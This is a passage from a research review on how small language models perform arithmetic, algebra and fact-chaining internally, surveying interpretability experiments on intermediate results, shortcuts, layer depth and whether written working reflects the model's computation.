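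A smaller model shows similar traces. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 8,547 expressions of single-digit numbers that mix addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, such as 2 + 3 × 3. The model answered 4,401 correctly, about half. In 63.6 percent of those, the logit lens showed the intermediate result (9 in this example) as the top prediction in some layer from 16 onwards, most often around layers 18 and 19. It always became the top prediction just after an MLP, which fits the role of MLPs in single sums.

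Some of these matches could be coincidences. In (4 + 3) × 1, for example, the intermediate result and the answer are both 7. The researchers also swapped parts of the vectors for "+" and "×", and in several cases this made the model favour the answer it would get by doing the operations in the wrong order, such as 15 instead of 11. The vectors evidently contain information about the order of operations, and the model uses it. But the researchers never changed the intermediate result itself, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the 9.

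Intermediate results would have to appear early enough to leave layers for the next step. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tracks the predictions of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 20 billion parameters, through its 44 layers. For two-number sums below 100, the correct result became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, this happened only in the last layer. A model that needs every layer for one addition has none left for a second operation, and GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 percent of problems with three numbers. Because it solved so few, the study can't show how a more capable model handles several steps. Llama-3-8B reaches its answers to three-number sums earlier, about three quarters of the way through its layers.

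### Algebra with variables

In algebra problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, the intermediate result is a named variable, B. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to give A immediately, without written working, in problems of this kind with single-digit numbers. It answered 69 percent correctly. Small models can therefore solve some simple algebra without writing out the steps, though these are about the easiest problems with two dependent steps.

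The model reads B = 3 + 2 several tokens before it has to answer, so it could compute B = 5 early and store the result. Merin tested this by pasting in vectors after every layer at once, at all five positions between B's equation and the position just before the answer. These positions hold the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the "A" and "=" that begin the answer line.

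The test pairs problems that have the same answer but different values of B. The problem above can be paired with A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2, since both have the answer 6. If the five positions hold the value of B, pasting their vectors from the second problem into the first should make the model add 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. The model's answer matched this kind of prediction in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the vectors at the number that differs in B's equation, changing 3 + 2 into 2 + 2, the model gave the predicted answer in 88 to 90 percent of pairs.

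So Qwen2.5-7B doesn't carry B forward as a separate value once its equation has ended. It might still carry a finished answer, but pairs with equal answers can't reveal that, so Merin ran a second test on pairs with the same first equation and different answers. Pasting in the five positions produced the partner's answer in about 8 percent of pairs, mostly because of the "=" right before the answer. That effect is too large to dismiss, but small enough to mean that the model does most of the computation at the last position.

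The model also computes the answer in its late layers. Changing the vectors at the original numbers affects the answer until layer 23 of 28, but has almost no effect after that. At the last position, a probe can read the answer 42 percent of the time after layer 20 and 77 percent after layer 24. If the model computes B first and then adds 1, it has only a few layers to do both.

The model may not compute B at all. Single digits allow few possible problems, and Merin notes that the results also fit a memorised table of answers for each combination of three numbers. Such a table would be impractical for larger numbers.

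Li and colleagues tried a similar format with longer numbers, x = 523 − 54 and y = 172 + x, and asked for y. The intermediate results followed the same three patterns as in ordinary expressions, which suggests the model processes a short chain of equations much like a single expression.

Merin also tested word problems of the form a + b − c on Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers up to four times before each token. A trace of a + b was present just before the last digit of the answer, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation that remained after Merin removed the effects of the original numbers and the answer. In 42 + 20 − 15, a 62 in the vector could be a step on the way to 47, or it could be 47 with the 15 added back. When Merin replaced the trace with one from another problem, the written digit changed to match in about 4 percent of pairs of problems, compared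 with 91 percent when Merin replaced the answer's own trace. A random replacement had the same effect in 0.3 percent of pairs, so the model may make slight use of a + b.

### A clear case from factual recall

Qwen2.5-7B computes and uses unwritten intermediate results when it chains facts. Merin asked it for the capital of the country that a given city is in. For Lyon, the model has to get from the city to France and then to Paris, and it never writes the country's name.

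Merin replaced only the part of the vector that represents the country, at the last token of the city's name. In 79 percent of pairs, the model then gave the capital of the other country. Replacing a random part of the same size had no effect. This result is much stronger than the one for LLaMA-2-7B, where strengthening the bridge often failed to change the answer. However, this type of question is easy, and the model knows the cities involved.

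The same test shows that a readable intermediate result isn't enough to prove that the model uses it. From layer 12 onwards, the country was also readable at the last position of the prompt in at least 92 percent of cases, yet replacing the entire vector there made no difference up to layer 20. The traces of intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B could also be unused.

Facts may be easier to chain because the first step needs only one item. The model can retrieve "France" as soon as it has read "Lyon", and the two appeared together many times in its training data. To get 62, it first has to bring two numbers together. Qwen2.5-7B has retrieved the country by layer 4, which leaves most of the network for the second step. In the algebra problems, the numbers reach the last position only near the end of the network.

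### Do later layers take further steps?

If a model solves a problem one step at a time, later steps should happen in later layers, and problems with more steps should use more of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found little sign of either.

For arithmetic, Csordás and colleagues erased one token at a time in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing its vector at a given layer with an uninformative average. All the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. If the model worked from left to right, the later numbers should have mattered until later layers, so they conclude that the model isn't combining results step by step.

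This experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the last position can collect all the numbers it needs in two layers near the middle. Erasing the original numbers after that has no effect, whether the last position adds them in sequence or all at once.

Csordás and colleagues got more informative results from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Layers in the second half mattered for the model's prediction but had little effect on one another, so they seem to adjust the prediction separately instead of building on each other's results. The model also didn't rely more on later layers for harder competition problems or questions with more hops, though the researchers used only 20 examples for each level.

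Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these tests on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth, the layer at which a model stops building up new information and starts refining its prediction, in three ways:

- the layer where the network's updates switch from mostly cancelling what is already in the vector to mostly reinforcing it;
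- the layer where the logit lens prediction has closed at least half of its largest gap to the final prediction;
- the layer where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap clearly with the final top five.

The table gives the results on GSM8K for the versions that follow instructions.

| Model | Layers | Updates reinforce | Gap halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
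| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

By the first measure, all four models reach this point about 70 to 75 percent of the way through their layers. The 7-billion-parameter model has as many layers as the 1.5-billion-parameter model and no greater effective depth. The 32-billion-parameter model has more than twice the effective depth, which may contribute to its better scores in Kurtulush's tests when models answer without written working.

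But more active layers don't necessarily mean more steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors in Qwen2.5-14B from those in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative height matched best, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The larger model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers.

Harder problems didn't increase effective depth much either. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first measure gave layer 17 on everyday sentence completion, 20 on GSM8K and 18 on a high-school mathematics contest. Training models to write long chains of thought didn't increase effective depth. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests.

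*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) gives the later layers a larger role. It reports that removing middle and deep layers seriously harms reasoning, while retrieving information depends mostly on shallow layers, though the pattern varies with the task, the measure and the model. These findings are compatible with the results of Csordás and colleagues, since a layer can be essential to an answer without passing anything to the layers above it.

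*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern, "guess-then-refine". In several open-weight models, the top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. When the answer to a factual question is several tokens long, its first token takes more layers to settle than the later ones do. So models use more layers for some tokens than for others, even if they don't use more for harder problems.

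The transformer design doesn't force models to work this way. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger when the models weren't also trained to predict the questions. When the researchers trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics, the way it used its layers mostly stayed the same. Training on general text therefore seems to be part of the reason, perhaps because it mostly rewards a good immediate guess at the next word.

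### Large tables of shallow circuits

These results suggest that a language model may work like a very large table of shallow circuits, each handling one narrow kind of problem in a few layers. In this picture, the model selects circuits by scanning the prompt, which takes little step-by-step work. A wide network can store a great many circuits because they share neurons.

On this view, Llama-3-8B solves 42 + 20 − 15 with a circuit, or a loose group of rules, for sums of the form A + B − C, rather than by running an addition circuit and then a subtraction circuit. That would explain why the same model does so badly on A − B + C, which would need its own circuit. The view is also consistent with the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found for single sums and the fixed depth that Csordás and colleagues report. It would be good news for safety, because developers could in principle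 find and remove harmful circuits one at a time, without worrying about long hidden plans in a single forward pass.

Finding shallow circuits doesn't show that the whole computation is shallow, because circuits can be joined together. Every long computation consists of short ones, just as a computer program consists of simple operations. Circuits are easy to join in a transformer because all its layers share the same residual stream. Csordás and colleagues also question how a model could handle the enormous variety of problems that arise from combining familiar parts if it had to learn a separate circuit for every situation.

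Qwen2.5-7B computes an intermediate result when it goes from a city to its country and then to that country's capital, and the second step uses that result. It is more plausible that small models do without intermediate results in short sums with small numbers, where a model can often get the answer without one and where replacing the suspected one has so far had little effect.

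## What evidence separates multi-step reasoning from a shortcut?

A right answer to 42 + 20 − 15 doesn't show whether the model first computed 62 or took a shortcut. To find out, researchers need cases in which computing the intermediate step and taking the shortcut would lead to different answers. They can create these by changing the problem, controlling what the model sees in training, or changing the vectors inside the model.

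### Changing the problem

The simplest test is to add steps to the problem. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its accuracy over n steps is 0.95ⁿ, or 77 percent for five steps and 60 percent for ten. A shortcut that fits only one form of problem should fail as soon as the form changes. Real accuracy curves are harder to interpret because a model that does take steps will also fail abruptly when it runs out of layers, while a shortcut that adds up a list of signed numbers may work as well for ten numbers as for three.

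It helps to check first that the model can do each step separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures a "compositionality gap", the share of problems that a model gets wrong even though it can do every step alone. On four two-step tasks, one of them arithmetic, the gap fell from 72 percent for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter model. Knowing the steps therefore isn't enough to combine them, but the gap doesn't show how a model solves the problems it gets right.

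In algebra problems, a researcher can also list the same equations in a different order. If accuracy collapses, the model relied on the order, but it may not have used a shortcut. A model that reasons in steps may do worse on "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2" than on the reverse order, because it can't work out A until it has read the second equation. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since a shortcut that uses only the numbers, regardless of their order, would be unaffected.

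Testing a model on new numbers rules out plain recall, but not subtler shortcuts. There are about a million problems of the form A + B − C with numbers from 0 to 100, so Llama-3-8B is unlikely to have memorised the answers to random ones. But it could still use a shortcut that applies to new problems, such as the rule that gives the last digit of 42 + 20 − 15, which works for any three numbers.

A model's wrong answers can be more informative than its right ones about whether it reasons in steps. For example, (8 + 4) × 3 is 36, but a model that gets 13 for the sum and then multiplies correctly will answer 39. Multiplying by 3 triples any error in the sum, so a mistake in the first step should always put the final answer off by a multiple of 3. A shortcut that favours multiples of 3 would produce the same pattern, so the researcher should also check whether the model answers 13 when asked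 for 8 + 4 alone.

Published tests of this kind on small models are hard to find. The nearest result comes from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which mainly studies addition in Gemma 2B IT, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Simple probes could read both the answer the model was going to give and the correct answer, and could predict errors. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model never computed the right one. This makes it harder to trace an error to a particular step.

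### Replacing 62 with 30

The most direct test is to change the intermediate result inside the model. Suppose a researcher has found the part of a vector that seems to hold 62 during a run on 42 + 20 − 15. She runs the model on 18 + 12 − 4, where the first two numbers add to 30, and copies the corresponding part. She then repeats the first run with the copied part in place of the 62. If the model uses this intermediate result, it should subtract 15 from 30 and answer 15.

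| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 15 | The model uses the pasted sum: 30 − 15 |
| 47 | The pasted part has no effect |
| 26 | It carried the other problem's answer, or all its numbers |
| 39 | It carried only the second number: 42 + 12 − 15 |
| 23 | It carried only the first number: 18 + 20 − 15 |

10 + 20 − 15 would be a poor choice for the second problem. Its first two numbers also add up to 30, but its answer is already 15, so the researcher couldn't tell whether she had pasted in a sum or a finished answer. She also needs to test many pairs of problems and, for comparison, replace a random part of the vector.

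The hard part is finding what to replace, because the vector at the last position may hold 42, 20 and 15 as well as 62. One method, distributed alignment search, learns a set of directions to swap. If h is the vector in the original run and h′ the vector from the other problem, the new vector is

h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h),

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. The formula replaces whatever h contains along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R to make the predicted answers as likely as possible. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

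An unchanged answer of 47 doesn't prove that the model takes no steps. It may first subtract 15 from 20 to get 5, or 15 from 42 to get 27. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore tested every pair of numbers in sums of the form X + Y + Z. Their model was GPT-2 small, a research model with about 124 million parameters, which they had trained to solve all such sums of numbers from 1 to 10.

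Pîslar and colleagues could swap each number separately up to layer 4 of 12. By layer 11, only swaps of the complete sum worked. Between those layers, X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs, but swapping it gave the predicted answer only some of the time. It probably fitted better because the model reads X and Y before Z. They found no layer where the model had clearly finished one addition but not begun the next. They conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so a single description of the method may not fit even one model on one simple task.

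Swapping vectors between problems has given only weak evidence that small models do arithmetic in steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick had a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model add 10 or 100 to a number and double the result. For 922 and 100, the steps are 1,022 and 2,044. The model often answered correctly with no intermediate result visible in the logit lens. When the researchers pasted in vectors from another problem, the original answer became less likely and that problem's answer more likely. This resembles the 26 in the table, so the vectors may have held finished answers. The model could also double first, which would make the intermediate result 1,844.

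Merin ran a similar swap on Qwen2.5-7B, using algebra problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2. In the model's vector at the end of B's equation, replacing only the copy of the last number produced the predicted change in 88 percent of pairs. Replacing the vector's information about B other than such copies did so in about 4 percent. The method can detect unwritten values when they matter. Merin trained five six-layer transformers on a task that requires an unwritten value, and the swap detected one in all five. It detected none in transformers trained on a similar task that doesn't require one.

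Other possible cases of multi-step reasoning are still untested. In Llama-3.2-3B, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues saw 12 appear in the logit lens before the answer to (8 + 4) × 2. A natural next experiment is to replace the model's internal representation of 12 with that of 10 and check whether it answers 20.

### Ordered and shuffled equations

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, combined several of these tests. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of equations such as

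m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22,

and asked for the last variable. Each equation after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. The arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that counting starts again at 0 after 22, so every value fits in one token. Training problems had one to five steps. The researchers excluded test problems whose earlier calculations, apart from the first step, had appeared in training, so that the model couldn't look up memorised intermediate results.

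When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step ones, although it had not been trained on problems that long.

To look for the steps inside this model, Lin and colleagues then changed the first number in a problem and used activation patching to find where the change mattered. The strongest effects were at the end of each equation and appeared in higher layers with each successive equation, as expected if each step builds on the last.

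A second experiment tested whether the model passes on the value of d or the numbers used to compute it. In a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, the value of d is 15. Changing this to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 replaces two numbers but leaves d at 15. Patching then had little effect after the second equation. When the change also altered d, the effect continued into the later equations. After the second equation, then, the model evidently uses the value of d and not the original numbers.

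Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation takes six tokens. With a limit of six, the model could no longer solve five-step problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could reach the previous equation's result. So the model can work by passing information from one equation to the next. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that a very small network computes steps it doesn't write out.

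After training on shuffled equations, the same design's accuracy on five-step problems fell to 43 percent in forward order and was about the same in reverse or random order. Accuracy depended on how often an equation subtracted a variable, as in z = 11 − m. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems in forward order for three models trained on shuffled equations.

| Equations that subtract a variable | 12-layer GPT-2 (%) | 24-layer GPT-2, more data (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
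|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 79 |
| 3 | 5 | 92 | 62 |
| 4 | 3 | 47 | 40 |

Random guessing among 23 values would be right about 4 percent of the time, so the 12-layer model has no working method once two equations subtract a variable. Lin and colleagues explain this with a shortcut, in which a model adds up all the numbers using the signs in front of them. If the second equation were z = m − 11, the shortcut would give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is right. For z = 11 − m, it gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23, but the right answer is still 22 because m is 11 and z is 0.

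Patching supports this explanation. The researchers patched three-step problems in a 24-layer GPT-2 that they had trained on shuffled equations. The vectors at a variable's position affected the answer only when the equation subtracted the variable, not when it added the variable or subtracted a number from it. This model seems to look for the intermediate result only when it can't skip it, so a shortcut and a more step-like method may coexist in the same network.

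The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B bear most directly on small models. Lin and colleagues trained the existing model further on the shuffled problems. With four subtracted variables, it was right 40 percent of the time in forward order, 69 percent in reverse order and 61 percent in random order. They count this as the same failure, but these scores are at least nine times better than guessing. The scores could come from a shortcut that sometimes works, or from real multi-step reasoning that is less reliable when the model subtracts a variable. The researchers didn't examine this model's internals to determine which.

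Researchers tested four large models from 2024 on three-step problems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models received no extra training and had to answer directly, and the researchers scored only replies without written working. As the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent, and the other models' accuracy also dropped sharply. The order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

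That comparison fits the shortcut well and is hard to explain if GPT-4o takes equally reliable steps one after another. But the evidence comes only from the model's answers, and a model that takes steps would show a similar drop if it often made mistakes when subtracting a variable.

A perfect score wouldn't prove multi-step reasoning either, because a better shortcut can solve every chain of additions and subtractions without computing an intermediate result. It reverses the signs of the earlier numbers whenever an equation subtracts a variable, which turns the example into 22 + 11 − 16 + 5 = 22. The internal tests on the ordered model are therefore more convincing evidence than its high scores.

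### Two controls from chained facts

Researchers who study chained facts have a similar problem. A model asked which country held the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year may correctly answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's in its training data, without recalling that she was born in 1984.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removes such questions. The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training data and kept a question only if its first and last entities never appeared in the same document. They also asked each model a version without the person's name, and dropped the question if the model still got it right. They counted only questions for which the model knew each of the two facts separately.

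Without these controls, the average score was about three times as high. In an older set of questions about celebrities, the first and last entities appeared together in public training data for 85 percent of the questions. Even with the controls, the best models combined the facts more than 80 percent of the time when the bridge was a country, compared with about 6 percent when it was a year. The bridge is a year in about 96 percent of the 7,232 questions, so the low overall scores mostly reflect the difficulty of year questions.

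The researchers could check the control exactly for a small model, OLMo 7B, because its training data is public. They could confirm that the first and last entities never appeared together in that data. The model chained the facts correctly at some point in training on 13 of 110 usable questions, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. The success rate is low, but direct association between the first and last entities can't explain the correct answers.

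In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) removed the shortcut by inventing the facts. They taught models that a character named Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Training also included 450 similar pairs of facts with the combined question and answer, to show the models what to do. The test used 243 other pairs.

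Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps they did no better than chance, and neither did the larger GPT-4o. One possible reason is that a model stores the second fact in earlier layers than the first, so it identifies "Hay" only after passing the layers that store her birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, this would make the model fail only about half the questions. Llama 3 8B also failed after being trained to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones.

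The same model, Llama 3 8B, did much better when only one fact was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model correctly recalled the real second facts, such as who created Scala, about 65 percent of the time, and answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly. No document could have linked the invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the two facts internally.

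Balesni and colleagues can't fully explain why models fail to combine two invented facts but succeed when one of the facts is natural. They suspect that a model learns "Hay" in two incompatible forms, one for producing it as an output and one for recognising it as an input, but it isn't clear why one natural fact would remove this problem. They warn that the failure with two invented facts may result from the artificial training, just as success with real facts may come from memorisation.

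Both controls also work for arithmetic because they break any direct link between the start of a problem and its answer. Random numbers partly serve the same purpose as the document search, but a model can still apply rules about last digits and rough size to numbers it has never seen together. An invented operation would block those rules too. A researcher could teach a model a random table for a new symbol, with entries such as 3 ⊕ 7 = 42, and then ask for (3 ⊕ 7) − 15. The model would have to retrieve 42 before subtracting. A failure would be hard to interpret, as in the experiment with two invented facts, but a success would be strong evidence of an unwritten step.

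### What counts as reasoning?

These tests rest on different ideas of reasoning. Longer problems, reordered equations and new numbers test behaviour, under which a model reasons if its method keeps working on unfamiliar problems. The controls for chained facts test whether a model can combine facts it learned separately. Tracing errors and swapping values test the mechanism, meaning whether the model computes an intermediate result and its answer depends on it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) generalises this last idea. Researchers may claim that a network follows an algorithm if they can match the algorithm's variables to the network's internal representations, and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching representation.

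A model can meet one standard and fail another. The rules of thumb in Llama-3-8B cover whole ranges of numbers, so they produce correct answers to sums the model has never seen. The GPT-2 model trained on ordered equations has a real step-by-step method, but it never had to learn which variable an equation refers to, because it was always the previous one. The model would probably fail on shuffled equations. Lin and colleagues regard even this reliance on a fixed order as a shortcut. Their title is accurate only by a demanding standard, which requires a model to track variables in any order as well as compute each step.

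*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as replacing one part of a problem with another that has always behaved the same way. Suppose a model has seen that 42 + 20 and 32 + 30 give the same result when followed by − 15 or by + 6. If it has also seen 42 + 20 − 27, it can work out 32 + 30 − 27 by substitution. The paper calls the set of problems that such substitutions can solve the coverage of the training data. Solving problems outside that coverage requires some other ability.

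One study trained GPT-2 models on two-step problems with 50 symbols and random tables in place of arithmetic, so that no general rule could help. The models did well on covered problems, especially where the training data contained many examples of the same equivalence, but did no better than guessing on the others. Parts of problems with the same intermediate result had similar internal vectors, and interventions showed that the answers depended on these vectors.

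A pattern matcher can form an intermediate result and use it, so the usual contrast between reasoning and pattern matching is misleading. If a group of vectors stands for 42 + 20, 32 + 30 and every other pair with the same sum, it functions as 62, and a model that uses it would pass the swap test. That test matters most for deciding whether a model takes unwritten steps, but researchers need problems outside the coverage to learn how well those steps would work on unfamiliar problems.

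Chang and colleagues name two ways a model can go beyond coverage. It can use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or apply the same operation at different places in a problem. The ordered GPT-2 model's success on six and seven steps looks like the second kind. Their experiments also suggest a difficulty with algebra problems that use the same variable twice. In y = x + 3, z = x × y, for example, z depends on x both directly and through y. On problems with this structure, the models formed a separate version of the intermediate result for each value of the repeated variable, so a given y had no single vector that a researcher could swap.

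Evidence about how a model works internally may also help predict its behaviour. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares 13 models and links success across formats to the use of the same internal parts. The researchers checked this by swapping activations between two versions of each problem.

### Results on small models so far

For arithmetic and algebra in small models, tests of behaviour are much further along than tests of mechanism.

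| Test | What counts as reasoning | Results on small models |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The method works on longer problems | Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lose accuracy on MATH as equations are added |
| Reordered equations | The model tracks variables in any order | Qwen2.5-1.5B copes with every order after training, but does worse with subtracted variables |
| New numbers | The method doesn't depend on familiar examples | Llama-3-8B solves random sums; Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B keep most of their GSM8K scores |
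| Separately learned steps | The model can combine them without writing | Shown for facts in Llama 3 8B; no comparable arithmetic result |
| Errors that carry forward | The answer builds on the intermediate result | No direct result; probes in Gemma 2B IT predict errors in additions |
| Swapped intermediate result | The answer depends on the intermediate result | Small effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Ouro-1.4B; unclear in Llama 3 3B |

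Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on shuffled equations would be a good model for the next swap experiment. It solves many five-step problems that the simple shortcut can't solve. If it does so by computing intermediate results, replacing one of them should change its answer by a predictable amount.

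## When a small model writes out its working, where is the answer computed?

Small models usually write out their steps before they answer, but they could still do computation that the text doesn't show. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) describes two possibilities. A model may "think to talk", which means it reaches the answer while reading the problem and then writes steps that only justify it. Or it may "talk to think", working out the answer as it writes the steps.

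The two kinds of model can produce identical text. Given 42 + 20 − 15, both might write "42 + 20 = 62, 62 − 15 = 47". The first kind's internal vectors contain 47 before it writes anything. In the second kind, 62 appears in the vectors shortly before the model writes it, and 47 appears later. So researchers have to check when each value appears inside the model, and whether the answer depends on the written steps.

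### When each value becomes readable

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, uses the same kind of algebra problem as Merin, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. Three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to set out its working. The model copies both equations and writes "B = 5", then returns to the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and ends with "A = 6".

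The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum such as 2 + 3 appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums. They ran the test on nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any position and layer for the small models and a larger one.

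| Model | B, before writing (%) | A, before writing (%) | B, during writing (%) | A, during writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 | 17.8 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 17.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.1 | 18.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 26.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 36.9 | 17.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.4 | 17.8 | 100 | 100 |

Before the model starts writing, the probes find almost nothing about the final answer, A. On five of the nine models, the probes score exactly 17.8 percent, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. The intermediate result, B, is partly readable at this point, and more so in the largest Qwen model. Both values become reliably readable only a few tokens before the model writes them.

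Changing the problems made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes could read the final answer in advance no better when the problem needed three steps, and barely better when the equations came in the order of calculation, which would have let the model solve them as it read. The researchers also added an equation that the answer didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. Before the model started writing, the probes read C about as well as B (44 and 48 percent). As it wrote, the figure for B rose to 100 percent and the figure for C fell to 24, so the model seems to finish only the calculations that it writes down.

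Qwen2.5-7B doesn't compute the answer until it is writing out its working, even though it can often solve these problems without writing any steps. Kudo and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one with only the results and one with only the answer.

| What the model writes | Correct answers (%) | B, before writing (%) | A, before writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every equation | 100 | 50.5 | 17.9 |
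| Results only (B = 5, A = 6) | 99.5 | 69.7 | 34.8 |
| Answer only (A = 6) | 77.8 | 69.1 | 40.8 |

Both values are easier to read in advance when the model has to produce them sooner. Qwen2.5-7B therefore appears to do more of the computation early when the examples don't allow it to write out its working, and to delay more of it when they allow it.

### Which written steps the answer depends on

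Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether Qwen2.5-7B relies on these values. They replaced the vectors for one equation, four layers at a time, with vectors from a different problem, then checked whether the next value the model wrote changed to the other problem's value.

The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the written equation just before it, "B = 2 + 3". Patching the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly only on the written "B = 5", not on either copy of "2 + 3". So the model computes B once, writes it down and later copies it from the text. The final answer depended mostly on the last part of the working. Several models from other families also relied slightly on the original problem when writing "B = 5".

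These results are weaker evidence against an early hidden answer than they may seem, because the researchers kept the rest of the written text fixed. Once the text says "A = 1 + 5, A =", the model can easily produce 6, whatever it had computed earlier. The experiment shows that the model uses its written steps when they are available. It doesn't test whether an early internal answer influenced which steps the model wrote, a question the researchers explicitly leave aside. The probe results make an early internal answer unlikely for these problems, at least in a form a linear probe can read.

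Garcia (2026) tested something similar in word problems without using probes. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, two small models wrote their own working for 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia interrupted them after each step to ask for the answer.

| Working written so far | Qwen2.5-3B correct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One step | 2 | 2 |
| Two steps | 14 | 8 |
| Three steps | 27 | 14 |
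| All steps | 56 | 49 |

The interruptions probably lower the scores, since Qwen2.5-7B did far better in Kurtulush's tests, both with and without working. Still, if these models had usually computed an answer before writing, they should have been able to give it after the first step. At that point, they gave the right answer to fewer than one in twenty of the problems they eventually solved.

### How far ahead the model looks

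A model might plan several steps ahead without having computed the answer in advance. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks to predict, from a single internal vector, the next eight tokens, the total length of the working and the final answer. They used a seven-billion-parameter model and the much larger Qwen3-32B. They had trained the smaller model from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on 12 kinds of task, and it writes much shorter working than Qwen3-32B.

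One task is to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a long string. The seven-billion-parameter model keeps a running count as it writes. When it had counted all but the last digit, the add-on network could predict the answer only 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 97 percent. The whole string was in the prompt, so the model could have looked one digit ahead, but the predictions showed no sign that it had. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump, from 51 to 94 percent. In another task, deciding whether a path connects two points, the answer also became predictable only once the model had traced the path in writing.

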